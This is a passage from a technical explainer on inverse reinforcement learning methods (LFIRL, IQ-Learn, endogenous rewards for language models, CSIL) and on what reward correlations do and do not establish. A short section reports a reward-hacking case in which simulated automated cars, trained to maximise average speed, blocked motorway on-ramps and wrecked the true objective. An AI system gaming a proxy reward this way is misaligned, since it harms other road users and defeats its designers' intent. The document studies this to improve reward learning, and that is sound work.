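The slopes leave an unknown offset in every state, so LFIRL trains another network, b(s), to supply it. The calibrated values are Q̂(s,a) + b(s) and V̂(s) + b(s), and each recorded transition then implies a reward:

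δ = Q̂(s,a) + b(s) − γ[V̂(s') + b(s')].

The loss for b adds three penalties: δ², a small multiple of b(s)², and the square of Q̂ + b at *absorbing states*, which are states, such as the end of a game, that the agent can never leave.

The penalty on δ² picks the offsets whose reward has the smallest average square over the data. Chen and colleagues justify it as a way to keep the offsets consistent with the Bellman equation, but when the reward is unknown, every choice of offset satisfies that equation for some reward. The penalty does discourage erratic jumps in b from one state to the next, which is useful with imperfect networks. It is still a reward normalisation, like setting one action's reward to zero.

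The two-state expert, who ends up in state 2 with probability 0.8 from either state, shows what the penalty selects. Minimising the average squared reward gives different answers depending on how often each state and action appears in the data:

| Data in the penalty | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four pairs equally often | −0.83 | 0.28 | 0.83 | −0.28 |
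| The expert's own long-run frequencies | −1.33 | −0.22 | 0.33 | −0.78 |

Both rows fit the expert's policy exactly. In the second row, staying in state 2 makes up 64 percent of the data, so the penalty puts more weight on shrinking that reward than on shrinking the others. LFIRL computes the penalty on demonstrations and reference trajectories together, so adding more of either would change the recovered reward even if every network were perfect.

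A less obvious defect of the penalty on b² is that it pulls the calibrated Q towards the level Q̂ had after the first stage, which is arbitrary because matching slopes does not determine it. With random transitions, δ² also contains the variance term that biases squared Bellman residuals.

Absorbing states provide better information about the offset. If an agent stays in one forever and earns no reward, its Q there is zero. (This requires measuring entropy relative to μ. With the plain entropy bonus, an absorbing state with two actions would be worth α log 2/(1 − γ), because the agent could earn the bonus forever by choosing at random.) But this condition fixes the offset only at the absorbing states. In a maze with 100 cells and one absorbing goal, the penalty must still determine the other 99 offsets.

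Demonstrations also don't always contain absorbing states. The maze demonstrations in the LFIRL experiments come from a public dataset, which the Farama Foundation's *Point Maze* page describes as one continuous trajectory between random goals, with "no terminal states". Whoever prepared the data split the trajectory into episodes at each goal. An analyst can declare the goal absorbing, and may well be right, but this has to come from knowledge of the task because the ball's movements don't show it.

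### Computing the reward

Before the last stage, LFIRL refits V to the calibrated Q by Gumbel regression. In exact arithmetic the refit would change nothing, because adding b(s) to every Q-value in a state raises V by b(s), so it can only correct errors left by the first fit.

The reward target for each transition is then Q(s,a) − γV(s'). A reward network learns to predict these targets from the state and action by least squares, with extreme targets clipped. The targets are fixed, so this regression avoids the bias that affects the offset penalty. Because V comes from the same Q, a wrong offset changes the reward only by potential shaping.

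### Experiments

Chen and colleagues tested LFIRL on PointMaze (a ball pushed through three mazes of increasing size), Franka Kitchen (a robot arm doing four household subtasks), Push-T (a T-shaped block pushed to a target position) and Adroit Hand Pen (a robotic hand turning a pen). The number of demonstrations ranged from 19 in the kitchen to 2,000 in each maze. They compared LFIRL with eight other methods, including adversarial, offline and diffusion-based ones, and averaged the results over five runs.

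For the mazes and the kitchen, they trained a new policy on each recovered reward with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and counted successes. LFIRL was best or close to best in most settings. They also compared every recovered reward with the environment's true reward on the same states and actions, using Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line relates the two, and Spearman correlation, which measures how well their rankings agree. The table gives LFIRL's correlations and training time in hours, alongside the best figure from any other method for each measure and task.

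| Task | Pearson: LFIRL | Pearson: best other | Spearman: LFIRL | Spearman: best other | Hours: LFIRL | Hours: fastest other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1.38 |
| Medium maze | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 2.65 |
| Large maze | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1.80 | 3.05 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1.87 | 3.33 |
| Push-T | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
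| Pen | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 1.71 | 3.79 |

Averaged over the six tasks, LFIRL's correlations are 0.77 (Pearson) and 0.85 (Spearman). The best averages among the other methods are 0.69 and 0.76, each from a different method. LFIRL is about two to three times as fast as the fastest alternative in most settings, and faster still when a trained diffusion policy already exists. Offline methods that keep the loop are also slower than LFIRL, which supports Chen and colleagues' claim that the speedup comes from removing the loop and not just from working offline. However, these times cover only recovering the reward, and training a new policy from it still requires one reinforcement-learning run.

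The choice of reference policy, μ, also affects the outcome. Chen and colleagues tested a uniform μ and a Gaussian μ taken from an untrained network on three simulated locomotion tasks. On a swimming task, the uniform μ scored 285, compared with 208 for the Gaussian and 316 for the expert. The uniform μ was also slightly ahead on a walking task, but the Gaussian did better on a hopping task, with 3,868 against 3,414. Chen and colleagues note that demonstrations alone can't separate an unknown reference policy from the reward, so the analyst must also supply μ.

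### What a high correlation establishes

A correlation of 0.77 with the true reward is more direct evidence than imitation scores, but it doesn't measure how well a method recovered the expert's preferences. The two normalised rewards for the two-state expert, one with zero reward for moving and the other with zero reward for staying, produce the same policy, but the correlation between them over the four state-action pairs is exactly zero. The smallest reward, in the first row of the offset table, has a correlation of 0.95 with one of them and 0.32 with the other. A method that recovered every preference perfectly could therefore score 0.95 or 0.32, depending on which reward the task's designer chose.

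So the LFIRL correlations are partly evidence that small rewards are a good guess for these benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence that the same guess would work elsewhere. Some of the other methods may also have scored lower because their rewards included harmless shaping.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a comparison that avoids this problem, called EPIC. Before taking the Pearson correlation, it converts each reward to a standard form that cancels potential shaping:

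C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. For the two-state expert, with uniform draws and with the reward written as a function of the two states (the next state reveals the action), both rewards turn into the same thing: 0.69 for ending up in state 2 and −0.69 for ending up in state 1. Their correlation is then 1. A test of this kind would separate errors in the recovered preferences from differences in normalisation. It is harder to run on robot data, because, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out, EPIC was designed for samples that cover nearly all possible transitions.

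The form of the true reward also matters. PointMaze has two, according to the Farama Foundation's *Point Maze* page. The sparse one is 1 within half a metre of the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the dense one rises smoothly as the ball gets closer. A learned reward without ties can't have a Spearman correlation above about 0.87 with a reward that is always 0 or 1, so the 0.91 in the small maze implies the dense version. Any reward that rose steadily towards the goal would rank states in much the same way as the dense one.

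A policy trained on a recovered reward can behave badly even when that reward correlates highly with the true one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed correlates with short commutes when everyone drives normally. But automated cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway flowing freely while everyone else stood still. The true reward, in thousands, fell from −2.3 to −57.4.

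Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a correlation can be trusted. Let r be the correlation on the behaviour of some base policy, and measure improvements over that policy in standard deviations. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r){improvement on the recovered reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)},

where χ² measures how far the new policy's states and actions depart from the base policy's. With r = 0.77, an improvement of one standard deviation on the recovered reward guarantees a true improvement only if χ² is below about 2.5. That means the new policy's states and actions may be, on average, at most about 3.5 times as frequent as they were under the base policy. A policy trained from scratch on the recovered reward has no such limit.

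The LFIRL results show the same gap between correlation and success. The small and large mazes have nearly equal Pearson correlations, 0.83 and 0.84, but policies trained on the recovered rewards reached the goal 98 percent of the time in the small maze and 31 percent in the large one. The reward recovered for the large maze may be flawed, or reinforcement learning may have failed to optimise a good reward in a harder maze. Gleave and colleagues warn that we can't tell which from success rates. Success rates can also be misleadingly high. If a user prefers A to B to C, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, an agent will behave perfectly when it can reach A but will choose C over B when it can't.

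## Learning a soft Q-function directly, in control and in language models

LFIRL uses separate networks for Q, V, the offset and the reward. Training one Q-function and calculating everything else from it is simpler. The policy is the softmax of Q, the soft value is the log-sum-exp of Q, and the soft Bellman equation then gives the reward. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) bases an imitation method on this idea. Other researchers have since applied it to language models, whose raw outputs have the same form as a Q-function.

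### From Q to the reward

Finding Q from a reward means solving the soft Bellman equation, because Q appears on both sides. Going from Q to the reward takes a single calculation. With α = 1,

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)).

This map from Q to r is the *inverse soft Bellman operator*. If the motorway has Q = −20 and leads to a junction with a soft value of −12, then with γ = 0.9 its reward is −20 + 10.8 = −9.2. Q-functions and rewards correspond one to one, so we can search over Q-functions instead of rewards.

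This change removes the inner loop. The objective behind the reward-policy loop, with a penalty on large rewards, is

max over r of { E_expert[r] − max over π of (E_π[r] + H(π)) − cE_expert[r²] }.

The averages here give a state t steps into a trajectory the weight (1−γ)γᵗ. If r comes from Q, the best policy is the softmax of Q, and it earns the soft value of the starting state, (1−γ)E[V(s₀)]. Nobody has to run reinforcement learning to find it, so the objective depends on Q alone:

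J(Q) = E_expert[Q(s,a) − γV(s')] − (1−γ)E[V(s₀)] − cE_expert[r²].

Along any trajectory, the discounted sum of V(s) − γV(s') cancels term by term until only V(s₀) remains. The middle term therefore equals E_expert[V(s) − γV(s')], and substituting this gives

J(Q) = E_expert[Q(s,a) − V(s)] − cE_expert[r²] = E_expert[log π(a|s)] − cE_expert[r²].

The first term is the behaviour-cloning objective, so on recorded data IQ-Learn is behaviour cloning with a penalty on the size of the implied reward. The transitions affect the objective only through that penalty.

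When the learner can act in the environment, Garg and colleagues estimate V(s) − γV(s') on a mixture of expert and learner data. The cancellation holds for any policy's trajectories, so in theory the objective stays the same, but they now also train Q on states the expert never visited. With continuous actions they cannot compute V exactly, so they train a second network to represent the policy and alternate between updating it and updating Q, which brings back part of the loop.

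### What the penalty selects

Without the penalty, J(Q) is the likelihood, and adding an offset to Q in any state leaves the likelihood unchanged. The penalty selects the offsets that minimize the squared reward on the expert's data. For the two-state expert, a very weak penalty gives the same reward as LFIRL's offset penalty does when LFIRL uses only the expert's data.

As a result, the selected reward always averages zero over the demonstrations. Adding the same constant to every Q-value changes no probability, so training can shift the Q-values until the average reward is zero. An expert who is doing very well and one who is doing very badly would therefore both appear to earn an average reward of zero.

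A stronger penalty also distorts the policy, because shrinking the expert's preferences makes the rewards smaller. With c = 0.25 and unlimited data, the learned policy moves out of state 1 with probability 0.74 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.73. The expert does both with probability 0.80.

Garg and colleagues also consider limiting the reward's range and requiring the reward to be smooth. Each choice corresponds to a different measure of distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, and each can select a different reward from the same demonstrations. The penalty is therefore a reward normalisation. It makes the answer unique but gives no information about which of the rewards consistent with the demonstrations is the expert's.

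### Results on control tasks

IQ-Learn was a large improvement over earlier imitation methods. Given one demonstration of a simulated humanoid walking, it scored 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313. The next best method scored 645, and generative adversarial imitation learning scored 233. On a hopping task, IQ-Learn matched the expert.

Garg and colleagues also report a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between the learned and true rewards on the hopping task, and conclude that the method is suitable for inverse reinforcement learning. But, as with LFIRL, a correlation this high also requires that the benchmark's designer chose a reward close to the one the penalty selects.

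No 2026 comparison appears to have repeated the measurement on the hopping task. The LFIRL experiments used other tasks, and no method in them averaged a Pearson correlation above 0.77. Garg and colleagues warn that their rewards depend on the environment's transitions and so can't simply be reused in another environment.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the *token-level decision process*, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The model computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax of the logits is its policy. Next-token training maximises the log-probability of each token in the training text, so it is behaviour cloning in which the expert is whoever wrote that text.

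In text generation, the transitions are known, and because they are deterministic, the variance term that biases squared Bellman residuals is zero. But the number of states is enormous: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a small change of wording leads to a state that was probably absent from the reward model's training data, which may explain why reward scores can change when only the wording does.

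Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the states form a tree. Suppose γ = 1 and two token rewards give every complete response the same total. Let D(s) be the difference between them, summed from the prompt to state s. Since only one path leads to s, D is a function of the state. The two rewards differ by D(s') − D(s) at each step from s to s', which is potential shaping. Every way of dividing a response's total reward among its tokens is therefore consistent with the same policy.

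A policy can determine how the total rewards of two responses to the same prompt compare, but not which token the reward came from. It also determines each token's soft advantage, log π(a|s), which measures how good the token is compared with what the expert could expect before choosing it.

### Next-token training with a penalty

If γ = 1 and the penalty is zero, J(Q) is exactly the next-token objective. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Beyond Imitation* for supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example responses. They conclude that fine-tuning also learns a reward for every token. The proof shows that the logits are one solution to IQ-Learn's problem, but without the penalty there are infinitely many, one for each choice of offsets.

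Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the penalty. They minimise

−log π(a|s) + λ(log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s'))²

on recorded text, with V calculated from the logits. The squared expression is the implied reward. They call the second term temporal-difference regularisation, because it ties the log-probability of each token to the change in V between one state and the next. Setting λ = 0 brings back ordinary next-token training.

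They fine-tuned models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on summarisation, translation and school maths. IQ-Learn slightly improved task performance and made outputs more varied. A training step with IQ-Learn took 196 milliseconds on the smallest model, compared with 189 for ordinary training, and 1,355 milliseconds on the largest, compared with 1,031.

Nobody knows the true reward behind human text, so to test the rewards, Wulfmeier and colleagues had each model write responses, added up the implied reward over each response, and measured the rank correlation between these totals and standard quality scores. For this test they used a version of IQ-Learn that also trains on some of the model's own outputs.

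| Task | Quality score | IQ-Learn | Next-token training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Word overlap with a reference (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | Phrase overlap with a reference (BLEU) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School maths | Correct final answer, without a calculator | 0.17 | 0.04 |

In this test, the rewards from next-token training contain almost no information about quality. The rewards from IQ-Learn are informative, and on the translation task their correlation with quality rose with λ. Training on the model's own outputs was important for consistent correlations, plausibly because it gives the model weaker responses to compare with the human ones. Information in the demonstrations therefore can't fully explain the correlations.

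### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a stronger claim. They argue that any model trained by next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model, which needs no further training. They treat the logits as a soft Q-function and apply the inverse soft Bellman operator with γ = 1:

r(s,a) = logit(s,a) − V(s').

They call this the *endogenous reward*. The difficulty is the state-dependent offset: adding 5 to every logit after a given prefix raises V there by 5 but leaves the training loss unchanged. Since the logit equals log π(a|s) + V(s), the endogenous reward is

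r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s'),

where the training loss constrains the first term and leaves V free.

Suppose a response has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, and V is zero at the prompt and at the end. If V is 5 after the first token, the tokens' rewards are −5.69 and 2.70. If V is −5, they are 4.31 and −7.30. The second token's reward can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative even though the model assigns the same probabilities to the text. A real network computes V with the same weights for all prefixes, so V is not random, but the training objective does not make it equal the expected future reward.

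In both cases the total is −3.00, the logarithm of 0.5 × 0.1. The V terms cancel between neighbouring tokens, which leaves

total reward = log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt) − V(end).

Li, Xu and colleagues set V(end) to zero. When two responses are to the same prompt, V(prompt) cancels, so the endogenous reward ranks them by their probability under the model. When the prompts differ, the unknown V(prompt) terms remain. This may partly explain the near-zero correlations that Wulfmeier and colleagues found in their test, which pooled responses to many prompts.

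Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even full knowledge of the expert policy would not reveal the true reward, and instead prove a bound on comparisons between responses. If the expert is soft-optimal and the model's log-probabilities are all within ε of the correct values, then the predicted probability that one response is better than another is wrong by at most αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens. An error in a probability can't exceed 1, so for 300 tokens and α = 1 the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0067. Every log-probability would have to be that accurate, even for tokens the expert almost never uses.

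### How well the endogenous reward ranks responses

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two responses. Guessing would score 50 percent. They compared the endogenous reward with four reward models trained on preference data, and with methods that prompt the same language model to judge the responses. The table shows accuracy in percent for the strongest method of each kind.

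| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 |
| Best trained reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
| Best method that asks for a verdict | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 |

Averaged over the benchmark's three difficulty levels, the endogenous reward scored 70.2 percent and the best trained model 70.1, even though the endogenous reward needs no training of its own. But its advantage comes entirely from chat. It is not much better than guessing for maths and code, where a likely-sounding answer can be wrong.

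Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also a poor model for testing the theory. Its developers had already tuned it with preference data and reinforcement learning, so its probabilities reflect more than next-token prediction. The result shows that a well-tuned chat model assigns higher probability to better chat responses, but it doesn't show that this ability comes from next-token training.

The score in the experiment also differs from the one in the theorem. Li, Xu and colleagues weight the reward of each successive token by a further factor of 0.93, down to a minimum weight of 0.03. In a 300-token response, the first 20 tokens then carry about half of the total weight. With unequal weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the V terms no longer cancel:

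score = Σ wₕ log π(aₕ|sₕ) + w₁V(s₁) − Σ (wₕ₋₁ − wₕ)V(sₕ),

where the last sum starts at the second token. The levels of the logits, which next-token training leaves free, now affect which response wins. The bound on comparisons doesn't cover this score.

In another test, Li, Xu and colleagues put a description of a professional role in the prompt and asked the model to choose between responses in four domains. With an academic role, it picked the preferred response in 77 percent of academic cases and 53 percent of entertainment cases. With an entertainment role, the figures were 30 and 72 percent. They take this as evidence that users can steer the reward with instructions. The result also fits the simpler description of the reward as a probability, since the role changes which responses are likely.

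### Training on the model's own probabilities

Li, Xu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward should improve the model. They prove that the gap between the expert and the new policy grows at most in proportion to the response length, whereas their bound for the original model grows with the square of the length. Both are upper bounds, so the original model isn't necessarily worse.

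If the training objective includes the entropy bonus, the original model is already the best policy for the endogenous reward, because the reward fits that policy by construction. Without the bonus, the best policy always gives the single most probable response. The experiment added a penalty with weight 0.01 for moving away from the original model. With this penalty, the undiscounted reward and α = 1, the optimal policy raises each response's original probability to the power 101 and rescales, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes about 10³⁰ times as likely.

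Training stops long before that point, and some sharpening can be useful. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. In Li, Xu and colleagues' example, the original model started writing computer code and never reached an answer, while the trained model solved the problem directly. They compare the trained model only with the original. Comparing it with a method that searches for high-probability responses without any training would show whether the gain is more than sharpening.

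*Beyond Imitation* provides a more informative test, because Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 example responses and then tried several rewards on the same prompts. The language model GPT-4o judged the results against the fine-tuned model on three benchmarks. Win rates are averaged over the benchmarks, and 50 percent means no improvement.

| Reward for each token | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
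|---|---|---|---|---|
| log π | 47.4 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Variant that keeps the V terms | 59.3 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| log π minus log π of a half-trained checkpoint | 61.9 | 57.4 | 60.3 | 64.1 |

Training with log π as the reward made every model slightly worse on average. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute this to response length. Every token adds a negative number to the total, so 50 tokens with probability 0.5 each add up to −34.7 and 100 add up to −69.3, which favours ending early. In the soft-optimal model, the entropy bonus exactly offsets these negative rewards on average. The bias towards short responses appears when training keeps the reward but drops the bonus.

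The successful version subtracts the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. Tokens that became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning get a positive reward, so longer responses no longer automatically score lower. This reward depends on the choice of checkpoint, and performance was best near the halfway point. The equivalence with IQ-Learn doesn't determine that choice, which comes from outside the theory, as an anchor action or a penalty does.

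Keeping the V terms gave lower win rates than the successful version on all four models. When γ = 1, the terms should not change the average update, because they add the same amount to the return of every action in a state, but they do add noise, and they matter more if V(end) isn't zero. Li, Vu and colleagues also tried discount factors from 0.93 to 1 and got the best results at 1, where the terms cancel. These results cast some doubt on the weights in *Generalist Reward Models*, although ranking finished responses and training a model are different uses.

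Li, Vu and colleagues also show that their reward can be used to find a mistake. In a correct solution to a problem about overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, they changed 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward. We should expect this from a log-probability, because a competent model would assign that digit a low probability given the question. This is a single example, and low probability would not expose an error that many people make.

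### Paraphrases

A reward for a response should depend mostly on what the response means. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested whether this holds for rewards based on token probabilities. They compared two kinds of reward model, starting from the same language models and training on the same preference data. An *implicit* reward model scores a response by β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities the model gives the response after and before training. An *explicit* one adds a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of the response into a score.

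In a controlled experiment, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and training favoured four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these responses perfectly. When the responses were reworded, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2 percent correctly, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. They had learned to score disagreement higher almost every time it was expressed in new words.

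A simplified case shows why training on some words doesn't carry over to new ones. Suppose each response is one token, and training adjusts only the final layer, which turns the internal representation into logits. Training on a comparison of "yes" with "no" changes that layer's weights for those two tokens. The logits for "sure" and "never" don't change, so the model learns nothing about which of them is better. In longer responses, raising the probability of "yes" can also lower that of "sure", because both words are likely in the same place. An explicit model avoids the problem if its internal representations of "yes" and "sure" are similar.

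With ordinary preference data and six models of up to 8 billion parameters, explicit models were again more robust to paraphrasing of the responses and to translation into French or Spanish. When the subject changed from general chat to maths or code, the implicit models did as well or better, so their weakness is specific to changes in wording.

Razin and colleagues also rule out a popular explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward model must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They trained implicit and explicit reward models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models classified 99.3 percent of new examples correctly and the explicit models 98.0 percent, yet the implicit models generated no correct routes.

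The 2 percent figure applies to rewards trained on preferences, and an endogenous reward should not be expected to collapse in the same way. But the endogenous reward also scores exact wording. If two answers with the same meaning differ only in their first word, which has probability 0.6 in one and 0.006 in the other, the second starts with a score 4.6 lower.

In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept the derivation of the endogenous reward but object that it measures how likely a line of reasoning is, not whether it is sound, a problem they call mimetic bias. To correct it, they sample several solutions, keep those that pass a check on the final answer, and build a consensus distribution from them. A shaping term then rewards the model for moving towards the consensus. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5 to 14.2 percent higher than with standard endogenous rewards.

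According to their proof, the shaping term preserves the optimal policies, so it can't correct which reasoning the reward ranks best, though it may speed up learning. New information about correctness must come from the check on the final answers, which also affects training through a separate loss that pulls the model's logits towards the consensus.

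## Using the log-probability of the expert's action as the reward

Much of the work in recovering a reward goes into finding the soft value V(s), the one number per state that the expert policy does not determine. V(s) is not needed to choose between policies in the environment where the expert acted. For that purpose, α log π(a|s) works as well as the true reward, even though it is only a trivial solution to the inverse problem. Several robot-learning methods use this fact.

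### Comparing two policies

Write J(η; r) for the expected discounted total of a reward r when a policy η acts from a starting state s₀. Let r be the true reward of a soft-optimal expert with policy π. A theorem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* covers any two policies η₁ and η₂, given the same transitions and discount factor:

J(η₁; r) − J(η₂; r) = J(η₁; α log π) − J(η₂; α log π).

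The proof is the refund argument for potential shaping. The true reward is α log π plus the shaping term V(s) − γE[V(s')], whose discounted sum along any trajectory cancels in pairs until only V(s₀) remains. Therefore

J(η; r) = J(η; α log π) + V(s₀).

V(s₀) is the same for η₁ and η₂, so it drops out of the difference.

Suppose an expert driver can take two routes home from the same junction, each with two choices of road, and let α = 1 and γ = 0.9. The driver makes the choices on the first route with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, and those on the second with probabilities 0.3 and 0.9. The discounted log-probabilities total −0.82 for the first route and −1.30 for the second, so the first is better by 0.48 in the driver's true reward. We can calculate this difference without knowing how the driver values tolls or scenery.

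The theorem doesn't help with questions that depend on V. Log π can't show which of two starting states the expert would prefer, because V(s₀) doesn't cancel when the starting states differ. It also can't predict what the expert would do under a different discount factor or different transitions, or show what the expert likes about a road. In a simulation with a known reward, log π had a correlation of only 0.37 with that reward and a mean squared error of 3.40. GenPQR, which started from the same estimated policy and used a correct anchor action, had a correlation of 0.72 and a mean squared error of 0.63.

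### Why train on a reward that the clone already maximises?

Training a policy on log π looks pointless, since the reward came from a policy in the first place. The mathematics partly supports this objection. Add the entropy bonus αH(η) at each step to the formula for J(η; r). The total becomes

V(s₀) − α E_η[Σ γᵗ KL(η‖π)],

where KL(η‖π) = Σ η(a|s) log[η(a|s)/π(a|s)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far η's action probabilities are from π's in a given state. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. So the best policy is π itself, and reinforcement learning with the same temperature can only return the policy it started with.

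But a cloned policy only approximates the expert policy. Behaviour cloning keeps errors small on average over the states that the expert visits. A small steering error can take the car somewhere the expert never went, where the clone had no training examples and makes larger errors. The divergence in the formula above runs over the states that the learner visits, so it matters whether the reward encourages the learner to return to familiar states.

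Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, designed a reward that does this. Their method, CSIL, replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a prior policy p(a|s), usually a uniform one. The optimal policy is then proportional to p(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α). Taking logarithms inverts this formula:

α log[π(a|s)/p(a|s)] = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s).

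The left side is the true reward plus a shaping term. CSIL clones the policy, uses the left side as the reward, and improves the clone by reinforcement learning in the environment. Watson and colleagues call this a *coherent* reward because the clone is already optimal for it. During reinforcement learning, the penalty for departing from the prior has a lower temperature, β < α.

At a junction with four roads, an expert might choose one road 90 percent of the time and split the rest equally among the other three. With α = 1 and a uniform prior, the reward is log(0.9/0.25) = 1.28 for the usual road and −2.01 for each of the others. The average reward for following the clone is 0.95. At a junction that is absent from the data, the clone should match the prior, so the reward for every road is log 1 = 0.

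If β = α, the penalty for departing from the prior also averages 0.95 at the familiar junction, so the net reward for following the clone is zero everywhere and a lost driver has no reason to find the way back. If β = 0.5, following the clone earns a net 0.48 at each familiar junction, or about 4.8 in total with γ = 0.9. For a driver three junctions away from the familiar part of town, getting back is worth 3.5. Choosing definite roads instead of random ones incurs 1.9 in penalties, so going back is worthwhile. The demonstrations don't show which roads lead back, so the driver has to learn this by trying them, which imitation alone doesn't allow.

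Watson and colleagues also rearrange the objective into two divergences. With the coefficients worked out again (their appendix has 1 − β/α in place of α − β), the learner maximises the discounted sum of

−α KL(η‖clone) + (α − β) KL(η‖p).

The first term keeps the learner close to the clone. The second rewards the learner for being in states where it has reason to act differently from the prior.

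Lowering the temperature also makes the learner less random in familiar states. For the four-road junction alone, setting β = α/2 squares the clone's probabilities and rescales them, which raises the usual road's share from 90 to 99.6 percent. If the expert is soft-optimal and the clone is accurate, the comparison theorem implies that a policy with a higher total of log π also has a higher total true reward. The learner can then earn more true reward than the expert, who gave up some for variety.

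A small grid world with one start, one goal and one forbidden square shows the benefit of returning to the demonstrations. The clone and CSIL both matched the expert's score of 1.237. Watson and colleagues then added a random wind, without further training. The expert scored 0.052, CSIL 0.044, and the clone and IQ-Learn 0.002 each. But a simple reward that only separated demonstrated actions from all others also scored 0.044, so the result supports rewards that draw the learner back to the demonstrations, not the log-probability in particular.

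### The clone's density away from the data

The incentive to return depends on the reward being close to zero in unfamiliar states, which an ordinary neural network does not guarantee. Suppose steering angles run from −1 to 1 and the clone's distribution on a familiar bend is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. The most likely angle has a density about 8 times that of the uniform prior, so its reward is 2.08. On an unfamiliar road, the network might extrapolate to an arbitrary angle with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward for that angle is 4.38, so a learner that maximises reward would leave the demonstrated route and steer at that angle on the unfamiliar road.

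Such errors matter less in plain behaviour cloning, which never searches for states where the density is high. In a one-dimensional example, Watson and colleagues found that a standard network gave strongly positive or negative rewards in arbitrary regions away from the data. On simulated robots, the researchers could not complete a comparison because rewards from standard networks were too unstable.

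CSIL's remedy is to replace the policy's final layer with a wide one that has periodic activation functions. This makes the policy behave approximately like a stationary Gaussian process, whose predictions return to its prior far from the data. The approximation isn't perfect, so CSIL also adjusts the reward during training, raising it on the demonstrations and lowering it on the learner's own actions. This brings back a mild form of the reward-policy loop. When there were few demonstrations, log π from the clone alone was not enough and this adjustment was crucial.

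In continuous control, penalising departures from the uniform prior made the policies diverge, so Watson and colleagues penalise departures from the clone instead. Following the clone then incurs no penalty, so familiar states are attractive at any β.

Tasks that end on success cause another problem, because if familiar states earn positive rewards, the learner can collect more by staying near the goal than by finishing. CSIL avoids this by subtracting an upper bound from the reward, which makes it negative at every step. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant is shaping and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. When policies can finish at different times, it can change their ranking, so the comparison theorem doesn't justify the subtraction. The information that finishing is good comes from the success signal, not from log π. On robot manipulation tasks, the negative coherent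 reward did as well as or better than a constant penalty per step, and its advantage was clearest with few demonstrations.

CSIL roughly matched the best earlier methods on simulated locomotion and did better on tasks with a many-jointed hand, where adversarial training was unstable. Starting IQ-Learn from a cloned policy helped little, because its reward starts random and training on it quickly destroys what the clone learned. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) deals with this by using the clone's log-probability as the initial reward, then alternating between reward and policy updates.

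A poor clone is still a serious limitation for CSIL. CSIL solved some tasks from a single demonstration even though the clone was ineffective, but it struggled on a humanoid task with 376 state variables, even with 200 demonstrations. It also failed to learn from images how to put a square nut on a peg, a task on which cloning failed despite plentiful data.

### Improving a large behaviour model

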